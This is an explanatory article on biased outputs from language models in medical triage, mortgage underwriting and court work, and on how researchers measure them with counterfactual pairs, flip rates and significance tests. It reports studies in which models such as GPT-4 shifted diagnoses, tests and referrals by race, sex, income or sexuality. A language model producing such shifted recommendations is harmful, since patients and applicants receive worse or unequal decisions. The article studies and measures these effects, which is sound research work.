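# Biased outputs from language models in high-stakes decisions in healthcare, finance and law

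## Language models in medical, credit and legal decisions

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow those it has received so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People now ask them questions that once went only to doctors, loan officers and judges, such as whether a chest pain needs an ambulance, whether an applicant can afford a mortgage, or what a long set of court papers contains.

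A language model's decision can depend on details that should not affect it. For example, a model might recommend a loan to an applicant with one name and refuse an otherwise identical application under another. The name is an arbitrary cue, a detail that should carry no weight under the rules or purpose of the decision. "Bias" here means a systematic shift, in which adding or changing such a cue moves the model's decisions in a consistent direction. It does not include random variation between runs or errors that affect everyone equally.

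### From a written case to a recommendation

Take a patient's message that ends by asking whether to go to hospital. The software first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numerical settings. It combines the lists, so that "cold" counts differently beside "sweat" than beside "weather", and computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

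p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when raised. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same case can receive different answers on different runs. An operator can remove most of this variation by setting the temperature close to zero, so that the software nearly always takes the highest-scoring token. Tiny differences in the order of the hardware's arithmetic can still change which token is chosen when the top scores are nearly equal. Many current models also write out step-by-step working before they answer. The model computes each sentence from the text before it, so an early remark about "an anxious patient" can influence the recommendation.

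The formula also implies that a cue adding a given amount to an answer's score is more likely to change the outcome in a borderline case than in a clear one. As an invented example, suppose the model is choosing between "emergency department" and "wait" at a temperature of 1, and a phrase in the message adds 0.3 to the score of the first answer. If the two answers were level, the probability of "emergency department" rises from 50% to about 57%. If it was already 95%, it rises only to about 96%. A real phrase would not add the same amount in every case. Near zero temperature the difference is greater, because the phrase can reverse the answer in the level case but leaves it unchanged in the clear one.

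A language model processes symptoms, surnames and spelling mistakes all as tokens, with nothing to mark which are evidence and which are irrelevant. Training determines how much each one changes the model's scores.

### How training could teach a response to social cues

In pretraining, the first of two broad training stages, developers adjust a model's settings until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of human writing, which can include case reports, court judgments and forum posts about credit. If doctors in that collection attribute women's pain to anxiety more often than men's, a model that predicts their notes well will reproduce that pattern. Some associations between personal traits and outcomes are useful, since age and sex change the probability of many diseases. But pretraining reinforces both these associations and those that result from unequal treatment,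 because both improve prediction.

In the second stage, developers collect human judgments about which of several answers is better and adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. People tend to prefer answers that match their tone, acknowledge their distress and accept their account of their own situation. Training on these preferences could lead a model to rate a frightened message as more urgent than a calm one describing the same symptoms, or to agree with a relative who insists that nothing is wrong. Developers also use this stage to train models away from discriminatory answers, but this training could overshoot and make a model favour the group one would expect it to disadvantage.

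These mechanisms are plausible, but tracing a particular shift to one of them is hard. Doing so requires access to the training data and intermediate versions of the model, which outside researchers rarely have.

### The difference from older scoring algorithms

Hospitals, lenders and courts used statistical scores long before they had language models. A conventional scoring algorithm takes a fixed set of fields, such as income or the number of past hospital stays, and returns a number that estimates one chosen outcome. The same values in those fields always give the same number.

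Such algorithms can be biased too, and the best-known case comes from healthcare. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast interview with Obermeyer from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes it as a widely used algorithm that underestimated the health needs of Black patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its designers assumed that sicker patients cost more, so they built it to predict each patient's future healthcare costs. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Equally sick Black patients therefore received lower scores and had a smaller chance of getting extra help, even when the cost predictions were accurate.

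Obermeyer's team could find the fault because the algorithm had one explicit target, cost, which they could compare with a better measure, the patients' actual illnesses. A general-purpose language model has no such target for an auditor to inspect. Given a whole medical record, it also takes in far more information, including the patient's name, the way the patient writes and a nurse's aside about the patient's manner. Tone could not have directly affected the hospital algorithm's score, because no field recorded it. But a language model is easier to study in one way, because a researcher can change a single word in a case and run both versions a thousand times.

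### Four roles

How a shift in a model's output affects a person depends partly on who handles that output next. When a model advises the public directly, the user may ignore the advice, but no professional checks it first. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give consumers health guidance, including advice on how urgently to seek care.

A model can also summarise or prepare a file for someone else to decide on. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reports that TD Bank's first AI agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using other software.) A model in this role can influence a decision even if it makes no recommendation. If its summary leaves out the explanation for a missed payment, for example, the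 loan officer may decide differently.

The other two roles are recommending to a professional and deciding with little review, and a pilot in Utah moves from the first to the second. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company Nolla Health offers adults in the state initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments without an office visit. The software's task stays the same throughout the pilot, but the physician's role changes in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the last stage, physicians review only a sample once a week, after the prescriptions are issued.

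Nolla's system illustrates the role a language model could play in choosing treatments, but it need not be a language model itself. It works from facial images and structured clinical data and can select only from preapproved treatments, which leaves far less room for stray wording than an open conversation does.

### What is in use in late 2026

In healthcare, far more people use chatbots on their own than through anything regulators have approved. Within weeks of the launch of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, a company figure repeated in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The first two stages of Nolla's pilot in Utah cover a few hundred people. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion and August AI, and notes that two health systems, Intermountain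 and University of Utah Health, had signed on. A programme for refilling prescriptions has run since early 2026 and set off a dispute among doctors (Scripps News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). August AI's refill service had not begun by early October.

Nolla states that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations in real cases. This average cannot be used to determine whether the system is systematically biased, because it would be the same if the disagreements were scattered at random or mostly involved patients with darker skin.

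Much of the evidence comes from constructed cases, even for widely used products. To test how ChatGPT Health sorts patients by urgency, Mount Sinai researchers gave it 60 scenarios they had written. The test shows how the product responded to those scenarios, but not how many actual users received a given answer or what they did next.

Some lenders now use language models for credit decisions as well as paperwork. Stanciuc (2026), in *Vesta raises $30M for AI agents that work on mortgage decisions*, reported in October that US lenders use agents from the software company Vesta to review documents and validate data, and that some use them for underwriting, the judgment of whether a borrower qualifies. Agents and automated workflows handle about 40% of the tasks on Vesta's platform. Its chief executive, Mike Yu, says Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the work possible because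 it followed configured instructions over long stretches. He adds that lenders remain accountable for underwriting whatever software they use.

Vesta's product page, *AI agents for loan operations*, lists "initial underwriting decisions" among the tasks that agents perform in production. The list also includes running "AUS", the automated underwriting systems that mortgage lenders have used for decades. A language model now operates this older scoring software, and bias can enter when the agent interprets documents before the scoring or reads the result afterward. Vesta lets each lender assign any task to a person or an agent, so how much a human underwriter re-examines will differ between lenders.

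Vesta says its market share is below 5%, and only some of its customers use agents for underwriting, so language models are used through Vesta in the credit decision on fewer than one in 20 US mortgages. Other suppliers and lenders' in-house tools add an unknown number. Pennymac, for instance, uses generative AI tools from Amazon Web Services, according to Computer Weekly's *US mortgage provider moves beyond ‘superficial AI integrations’* (2026).

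Two industry surveys give very different figures for AI use in mortgage lending, and neither figure isolates language models or credit decisions. Kingsley (2026), in *Mortgage industry AI adoption lags financial services sector*, described a survey by the Mortgage Bankers Association, Boston Consulting Group and an association of state regulators. Nearly 95% of respondents were actively deploying AI for at least one purpose, and the average respondent had about 10 of 38 listed uses in production. Two months earlier, McNamara (2026), in *Mortgage lenders slow to deploy AI, despite being a priority*, reported that 17% of lenders had AI in live production workflows and more than 80% were evaluating it. Differences in samples and definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. Participants in the first survey account for about 40% of annual mortgage volume, which suggests that large lenders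 are heavily represented, and its 38 uses range from marketing to corporate functions.

*Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, in National Mortgage News, describes an experiment on bias in lending. Researchers at Lehigh University gave commercial models 1,000 applications drawn from 2022 federal mortgage data, altered the applicants' race and credit scores, and asked for recommendations. No lender acted on the answers. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were from earlier generations than the one Yu credits. National Mortgage News reported at the time that lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions, but the October report on Vesta has made that out of date.

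Courts have been more restrictive than healthcare or finance, at least officially. On 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales stated in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI is to support judicial decisions, not replace them. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the judiciary's October 2025 guidance to individual judges accepts AI as a possible help in summarising large bodies of text and in administrative work, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, announced common guidelines in September, as Carolino (2026) reported in *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI*.

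In July 2025, US federal judges were similarly advised not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to check everything it produces. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, reports this advice and draws on remarks by Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the federal judiciary's working group on AI. The uses Thomas described are clerical. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court where people without lawyers filed 49% of last year's appeals, uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use it to check filings against procedural rules.

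Courts have not always kept within these limits. After two US federal judges acknowledged the use of AI in preparing court documents that contained errors, the federal judiciary explained its recommendations in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. In May 2026 the Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales, predicted that AI would enter every part of lawyers' and judges' work and said the change had already begun (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026). Experiments in which a model sentences a defendant therefore test a task that English and US federal judges are instructed not to delegate to AI. Experiments on how models summarise or weigh a file are closer to current practice in chambers.

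## When a cue is arbitrary and how its effect is measured

To test for bias, researchers must first decide which details should count in a decision. Whether a detail is arbitrary depends on the rules or purpose of that decision. For example, a patient's sex is relevant to whether abdominal pain could be an ectopic pregnancy, but not to whether a swollen wrist needs an X-ray.

### Shifts, noise and unfairness

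The term "systematic shift" describes a model's behaviour without condemning it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used "bias" in this descriptive sense for their automated audit and left open whether each shift they found was unfair. An experiment can show that a detail changed the decisions, but whether it should have is a question for medicine, law or ethics.

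A shift is not always unfair. A model is correct to suggest pregnancy tests to women and not to men, for example. Unfairness can also occur without a shift. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that a model undertreating pain equally in every group would pass a comparison between groups, although every patient would receive worse care than they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls a complaint about such treatment non-comparative, because it concerns what a person was owed and not how someone else fared. The methods below detect only differences between versions of a case, so they cannot find this kind of unfairness.

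Random variation between runs, or noise, can be mistaken for a shift. Bellibatlu and Singh's team gave a clinical agent the same case twice, describing a patient with an abnormal heart tracing and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The agent recommended intensive care the first time but not the second. If the second run had described a patient of another race, the change would have looked like discrimination.

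### Sex, postcodes and hardship stories

Sex is a hard case in medicine because it changes the probability of many diseases. Before the test, Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore list which differences between groups a doctor could defend for each task, and in which direction, and they make no claim of bias about those. Writing the list in advance matters because people can find a medical explanation for almost any difference afterwards. Even when sex is medically relevant, a shift can still be too large. A slightly lower rate of heart disease among younger women could justify a slightly lower estimate, but not disregarding an abnormal heart tracing.

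A postcode helps a mortgage lender value a house, but it is doubtful as evidence about the borrower. It may be a proxy for race, because housing segregation links the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of proxies that disagree about postcodes. One defines a proxy as a detail that predicts repayment only because it correlates with race, which excludes postcodes because they also correlate with income and wealth. The other counts postcodes as proxies because their link to race results from past injustice.

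Redlining, the illegal practice of limiting loans by neighbourhood, shows that statistical accuracy alone does not determine whether a cue is arbitrary. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If white and minority residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores will be correct on average for both groups. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. The case for treating a postcode as arbitrary is therefore strongest when the applicant's file already contains better evidence about the individual.

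Hardship stories raise a different difficulty, because they mix emotion with facts. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) includes a case in which the rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. A moving account of housing insecurity does not change the score, so it is arbitrary under the rule. Without such a rule, a story about a lost job is evidence about repayment. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that hardship can indicate financial instability and that a patient's distress may correlate with the severity of the illness. When they extended their work to immigration law, they left out rules with many waivers, where an emotional account could legitimately affect the legal analysis. If a test asks a model for its general opinion of an applicant, without a fixed rule, a shift in the model's answers may be a reasonable response to new information.

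### The argument for using group membership

Many people would defend some shifts linked to race or sex on the ground that group membership carries information. The argument has four premises:

1. A decision should rest on the most accurate available estimate of the relevant outcome, such as default, illness or reoffending.
2. Group membership predicts that outcome, even among people whose files are otherwise alike.
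3. Adding group membership therefore makes the estimates more accurate for the people concerned.
4. A decision-maker may use any information that makes the estimates more accurate.

A decision-maker may use group membership, which economists call statistical discrimination. They distinguish it from taste-based discrimination, in which someone gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that it is often best to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the best available estimates of risk, and that these estimates may need to take protected traits into account. Women commit violent crimes after release less often than men with similar criminal histories. A risk score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk and can lead judges to treat them too harshly. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women for this reason.

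The claim that group membership predicts the outcome depends on how people record the outcome. Records of reoffending usually count arrests, not offences. For minor crimes such as drug use, police arrest Black offenders at a higher rate than white offenders who commit the same offence, so a model trained on arrests overstates the risk for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel raise this objection themselves under the name "label bias". The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied had a related fault, because its designers used cost as a proxy for illness. A pattern can also be a coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of training data in which every borrower called Jamila happened to default, which would lead an algorithm to give the next Jamila a lower score without good reason.

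Even when a group difference is real, using it can make predictions worse for some of the people it concerns. Standard training reduces the average error over everyone, so an improvement for a large group can hide a loss for a small one. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) sets out conditions under which adding group attributes reduces accuracy for particular groups, and gives mistaken "race correction" in clinical prediction models as an example. Developers can miss these losses because they tend to measure the benefit across a whole population and seldom for groups defined by several traits, such as older women.

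A bank can fit a scoring model to its own record of defaults, but a general-purpose language model learns its associations mainly from text. Even if women repay more often than men with identical finances, that difference does not determine how strongly a language model responds to a woman's name. Anyone defending the shift as accurate would have to show that its direction and size match the difference in repayment between otherwise similar men and women.

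The premises about what decisions should be based on are open to objections about fairness. Fairness sometimes seems to require ignoring a true difference. For example, airports screen every passenger's bag, even though some passengers pose more risk than others. Accurate data can also reflect past injustice. If discrimination left a family with less wealth, a lender who refuses them a loan because of their lower wealth adds to the original wrong. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that this gives the lender a moral reason not to refuse, though other reasons can outweigh it.

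The usual reply is that all prediction relies on generalisations. Even from a credit history, a lender learns only how people with similar histories have behaved. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects group-based inference altogether, but a weaker one to the view that decision-makers should use finer evidence than coarse groups when they can. Language models usually receive a person's whole file, so finer evidence is often available.

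US law rejects the last premise for some traits. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978, text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court considered a pension plan that charged women 14.84% more than men because women live longer on average. Both sides accepted the difference in lifespan, but the Court found the charge unlawful because the employment statute protects individuals and many women die earlier than the average man. The Court said that even a true generalisation about a class is "an insufficient reason" to disqualify someone it does not fit.

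The rule for credit has a similar structure. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a creditor may generally consider any information it obtains, but may not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis, such as race or sex. Disparate treatment is the legal term for treating an applicant differently because of such a trait. Constitutional law, by contrast, sometimes lets the government use a protected trait to serve a compelling interest.

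The argument therefore holds for some medical decisions, where doctors have measured the outcome well and the patient benefits from the better estimate. It fails for race and sex in US lending, even if every statistical premise is true. An applicant's sex may help predict repayment and still be an arbitrary cue in a loan decision, because the rules bar lenders from using it.

### Building a fair comparison

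Researchers test a cue with counterfactual pairs, two versions of one case that differ only in that cue. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed medical tests in which the clinical story stays fixed and only a single line describing the patient changes. That line always has the same grammatical form and number of words. The team adopted this format after an earlier design in which the versions meant to test limited English proficiency also differed from the others in form, so either difference could have caused a shift in the model's output.

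An explicit label is easy to control, but real files often reveal traits indirectly, through cues such as a name or a neighbourhood. These cues might shift a model's output even if the line "Black woman" does not, so a test of the label alone can't rule out their effect.

Names are more realistic cues but harder to interpret, because a first name that suggests a person's race may also suggest their age, religion or social class. If a model favours one name over another, any of these could be the reason. Researchers can reduce the problem by using many names for each group, with varied class associations, and checking whether the effect persists across them.

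Some philosophers doubt that anyone can isolate race or sex in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's view that social circumstances partly make up these categories, so the idea of two applicants who are alike "except for race" is a misleading fiction. Naftali Weinberger replies that an experiment can still vary the signals of race. This is enough for an audit, since a model receives only signals. But a pair test measures the response to one signal, while real groups of applicants also differ in income, schooling and much else, so the test can miss most of the difference in how a system treats those groups.

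Rewriting a passage can also change more than the cue. Someone who turns a calm message into a frightened one may add "my heart is racing", which is a symptom. When Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model write their variations, a quality check removed 42% of the candidate concepts because the rewrites changed other things. For medical messages, a researcher can ask physicians to read both versions and keep only the pairs for which the physicians would give the same advice.

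Adding a cue also makes a text longer, which could affect the answer regardless of what the added words mean. Chun and Elkins addressed this by comparing the added passage with irrelevant text of similar length.

Any edit to the text might change a model's decision, so *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares the targeted swap in each case with 20 random word substitutions of equal length in the same part of the text. The swap wins if it flips the decision and at least some of the random edits do not. A win rate above 55% counts as confirmation. This rules out general sensitivity to wording, but the test could be very strict. The swap cannot win a case it does not flip, so if the rate covers all cases, it must flip more than half of them, and a shift of a few percentage points would never qualify.

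### Counting the flips

Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 loan applications, writes each with and without the cue, and runs every version once. In 910 pairs the two decisions match. In 60 pairs the cue flips the decision towards approval, and in 30 it flips the decision away from approval. The net shift is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. The flip rate is 90/1,000, or 9%.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no decisions, uses only the 90 pairs that flipped. If the cue had no effect on any case, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. Ninety tosses give 45 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so 60 is more than three standard deviations too many. The test statistic expresses the same comparison:

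(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value above 10 less than 0.2% of the time. The researcher can conclude that the cue shifts decisions towards approval.

Now suppose that 45 pairs flip in each direction.

| Flips towards approval | Flips away from approval | Net shift | Flip rate | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 3 points | 9% | 10 |
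| 45 | 45 | 0 points | 9% | 0 |

The flip rate has not changed, but the flips no longer show a consistent direction. Two very different models could produce this result. One might approve each of 180 borderline applications half the time, whether or not the cue is present. Two runs on the same application would then disagree half the time, giving about 90 flips, split roughly evenly between the two directions. The other model might be deterministic, with the cue turning 45 refusals into approvals and 45 approvals into refusals. For example, a woman's name might help applicants in some occupations and hurt them in others.

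Repeating the runs distinguishes an undecided model from one whose decision depends on the version. If the researcher runs each version of a borderline application ten times, the undecided model approves it about five times under each version. The other model approves it every time under one version and never under the other. The researcher can then look for what the 45 favoured cases have in common.

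In Chun and Elkins's study of emotional stories, the decision flipped in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, about 45% of them towards the favourable decision and 55% away from it. They attribute these nearly balanced flips to randomness. Opposite effects in different scenarios could also produce such a balance, but none of the nine scenarios showed a detectable shift, which makes their explanation more likely.

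A flip rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model's decisions change when the input stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this by running 16 invented medical cases ten times each, unchanged. Decisions by their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs, almost the same as the flip rate in the example above. The rate was lowest for escalation to intensive care, at 2.2%, and highest for caution about controlled drugs, at 17.9%, a judgment for which the model had received no criteria. Across six models, overall rates ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

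Their formula shows how little a real effect can add to this background. Let p₀ be the probability of approval without the cue and p₁ the probability with it. Two runs of one version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which they call the instability floor. The expected flip rate between the two versions is:

average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose a cue raises the probability of approval in a borderline case from 50% to 60%. Two runs without the cue would differ 50% of the time and two runs with it 48% of the time, so the average floor is 49%. The squared effect (0.1² = 0.01) adds 1 point. The expected flip rate between a run without the cue and one with it is therefore 50%, the same as between two runs without the cue, even though the cue raised approvals by 10 points. So a flip rate no higher than the noise does not prove that a cue has no effect.

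Noise affects the net shift much less, because random flips in opposite directions cancel out. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) repeated its tests without any cue and found that the overall choice rates on its triage benchmark moved by 1.1 points on average, compared with 15 points with the cues it studied.

Bellibatlu's team nearly drew a false conclusion in an early trial. When they described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed, but 5 of 24 also changed when they repeated the original description word for word. They later found that someone had reworded one of the prompts for the original version, so this comparison was flawed too.

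Setting the temperature to zero reduces random variation between a model's answers to the same prompt but does not always eliminate it. In one set of tests, it removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of four models running on a local computer and 89% of it in the fourth. A model running on a company's servers still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. The setting also changes what the test measures. At zero temperature, a cue that moves the probability of approval from 49% to 51% reverses the decision every time. With ordinary sampling, the same cue changes the outcome in two cases out of 100. An audit should therefore use the settings of the deployed system.

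### Thresholds and borderline cases

Whether a cue changes a decision also depends on how much certainty the decision requires. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) divides a triage recommendation into an estimate of the probability that the patient needs emergency care and a judgment of how bad each kind of error would be.

Let R be the cost ratio, the number of times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. If the probability of an emergency is p, keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × R, and sending them has an expected cost of 1 − p. The two are equal when

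p = 1 / (1 + R)

The decision threshold is the probability of an emergency above which a patient should be sent for emergency care. For someone who considers a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. It falls to 1/11, or about 9%, if a missed emergency is ten times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

Suppose that R is 5 and a cue lowers the model's estimate by 5 percentage points. A patient at 20% falls to 15%, below the threshold, and the advice changes from hospital to home. A patient at 80% falls to 75%, and the advice is still to go to hospital. The cue has the same effect on both estimates, but a test that records only decisions detects it just in the first patient.

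The choice of cases can therefore determine the result. A test made up mostly of obvious emergencies and obvious colds will produce a small net shift even when the cue affects every estimate, while a test made up of borderline cases will produce a large one. In the repeated tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, only 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision gave different results across the ten runs. Net shifts from studies with different cases are not directly comparable, and a study's net shift predicts the shift among real patients only if its cases resemble theirs.

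A cue may also change the threshold without changing the estimate. Suppose a patient writes that they do not want to waste anyone's time. The model might still put the probability of an emergency at 20% but behave as if R had fallen from 5 to 3. The threshold would then rise to 25%, so the patient would stay at home.

Yamin and colleagues offer a way to tell these effects apart. They asked models for a probability in one conversation and a recommendation in another, then calculated the cost ratio that best explained the recommendations. Without instructions about costs, the ratio varied considerably between models and between settings for how much reasoning a model does. They calculated one ratio for each model and prompt. Doing so for each version of a counterfactual pair would show whether a cue had changed the probability estimates, the threshold or both. The remedy would depend on the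 result, since a model that misjudges symptoms needs better medical knowledge, while a model with a poor threshold may need only a clear statement of priorities. The method assumes that a model bases its recommendation on the probability it reports. Most of the models they tested reported poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 20% chance happened more often or less often than that.

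### Odds ratios and results that are not significant

Many studies report an odds ratio instead of a difference in percentage points. The odds of approval are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio is the odds with the cue divided by the odds without it, so a value of 1 means no difference.

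Odds ratios suit language models because adding a fixed amount to an answer's score multiplies the odds of that answer by a fixed amount. In the earlier example, the phrase added 0.3 to the score of "emergency department", which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 1.35 in both borderline and clear cases.

The same property makes odds ratios easy to misread. Doubling the odds roughly doubles a 2% chance, to about 4%, but raises a 50% chance only to 67%. The same data can also give more than one odds ratio. Suppose the model in the loan example approved 50% of applications without the cue and 53% with it. These overall rates give an odds ratio of about 1.13. A matched analysis, which divides the 60 flips towards approval by the 30 away from it, gives 2. Both are correct, but describing the 3-point shift as "double the odds" would give readers a poor idea of its size.

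By convention, a result is statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A result may miss that threshold only because the test was too small. If the researcher had tested 100 applications and found 6 flips towards approval and 3 away, the net shift would still be 3 points, but the McNemar statistic would be 9/9 = 1, far below the 3.84 needed for significance. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, would run from about −3 to +9 points. With 1,000 pairs, it runs from about 1 to 5. Very small tests cannot reach significance at all. With only four flipped pairs, the exact version of McNemar's test cannot give a probability below 12.5%, even if all four go the same way.

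Running the same few cases many times reduces the noise within each case, but it does not show how the model would respond to cases the researcher did not write. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore count cases, not runs, when they calculate uncertainty. They measured the model's self-disagreement at 13.6% in an earlier test with four cases and at 8.7% with sixteen.

To support a claim of no effect, a study needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any shift that would matter. Chun and Elkins treated shifts of up to 3 points in either direction as negligible, and their interval for emotional stories ran from −1.7 to +1.4 points. This is much better evidence than a non-significant result alone, but the choice of 3 points is a value judgment. They defend it as stricter than the tolerances they cite from lending and triage. Among a million loan applications, a 3-point shift would still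 change the number of approvals by 30,000.

The opposite mistake is to test many cues and report only the few that reach significance. *When Names Change Verdicts* involves 330 tests. If no cue had any effect, about 16 tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance, so the study corrects for multiple testing.

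## Race, sex, income and housing in medical recommendations

*Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) cites earlier research showing that staff in US emergency departments tend to give lower priority to Black and Hispanic patients and to patients on Medicaid. Early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 found a partly similar pattern, as might be expected of a language model trained on the writing of the same health system, but many later studies found shifts in the opposite direction or none.

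In *Coding Inequity*, a July 2023 preprint, Zack, Lehman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases in which the likely diagnoses should not depend on the patient's race or sex. They changed only those two details and ran each version 25 times. In 37% of the cases, the change significantly affected how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhoea first. In a case of a blood clot in the lung, it ranked panic or anxiety disorder higher for women than for men. Across the 19 cases, it also recommended advanced imaging less often for Black patients than for white patients.

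Zack's team also asked GPT-4 to invent patients with particular diseases. Of 50 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 49 were Black women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the association, since Black women make up far less than 98% of real patients.

### One case under 32 descriptions

In April 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a much broader test by Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. One version of each case had no social label, and the other 31 described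 the patient as, for example, Black, homeless, gay or high-income. The models had to judge how urgent the case was, which tests to order, where to treat the patient and whether to arrange a mental health assessment.

The models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often advised only basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. These differences remained after the researchers corrected for multiple testing, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

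Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the team compared each model's answers to the labelled cases with physicians' judgments and with the model's own answers to the unlabelled version. The comparison with the unlabelled version isolates the effect of the label. The comparison with physicians shows whether the resulting care was appropriate, but a model can differ from physicians even without a label.

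The study's best-known finding, as TechTarget reports it, is that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the models may also refer unlabelled patients too often. In a hypothetical case, physicians would refer 5% of patients, while a model refers 20% without a label and 30% with one. The labelled patients then receive six times as many referrals as the physicians think necessary, but the label accounts for only 10 of the 25 excess percentage points. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives the same ratio as a comparison with "other groups", which is a much stronger claim about the label.

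An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on the size of the shifts. It used 500 synthetic cases, 23 labels and nine models, which produced 432,000 responses. The table shows which labels changed each decision in the pooled results. The last column gives the average difference between labelled and unlabelled cases as a percentage of the answer scale, from the least to the most affected model.

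| Decision | Labels that increased it | Labels that decreased it | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent triage | Black, Native American, unhoused, transgender | – | 0.7–2.3% |
| More advanced tests | High-income | Low-income | 0.3–1.2% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | Black, Arab, Middle Eastern, unhoused, transgender | Middle-income, student | 1.0–2.4% |
| Mental health assessment | Gay or lesbian, bisexual, transgender, unhoused | – | 2.2–25.0% |

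The shifts in triage were small. The labels that raised urgency added 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points to the share of cases that the models rated urgent, and only two of the nine models individually showed a significant shift. The averages in the last column ignore the direction of each difference, so random variation between runs would push them above zero even if no label had an effect. An average of 1% is therefore weak evidence of bias.

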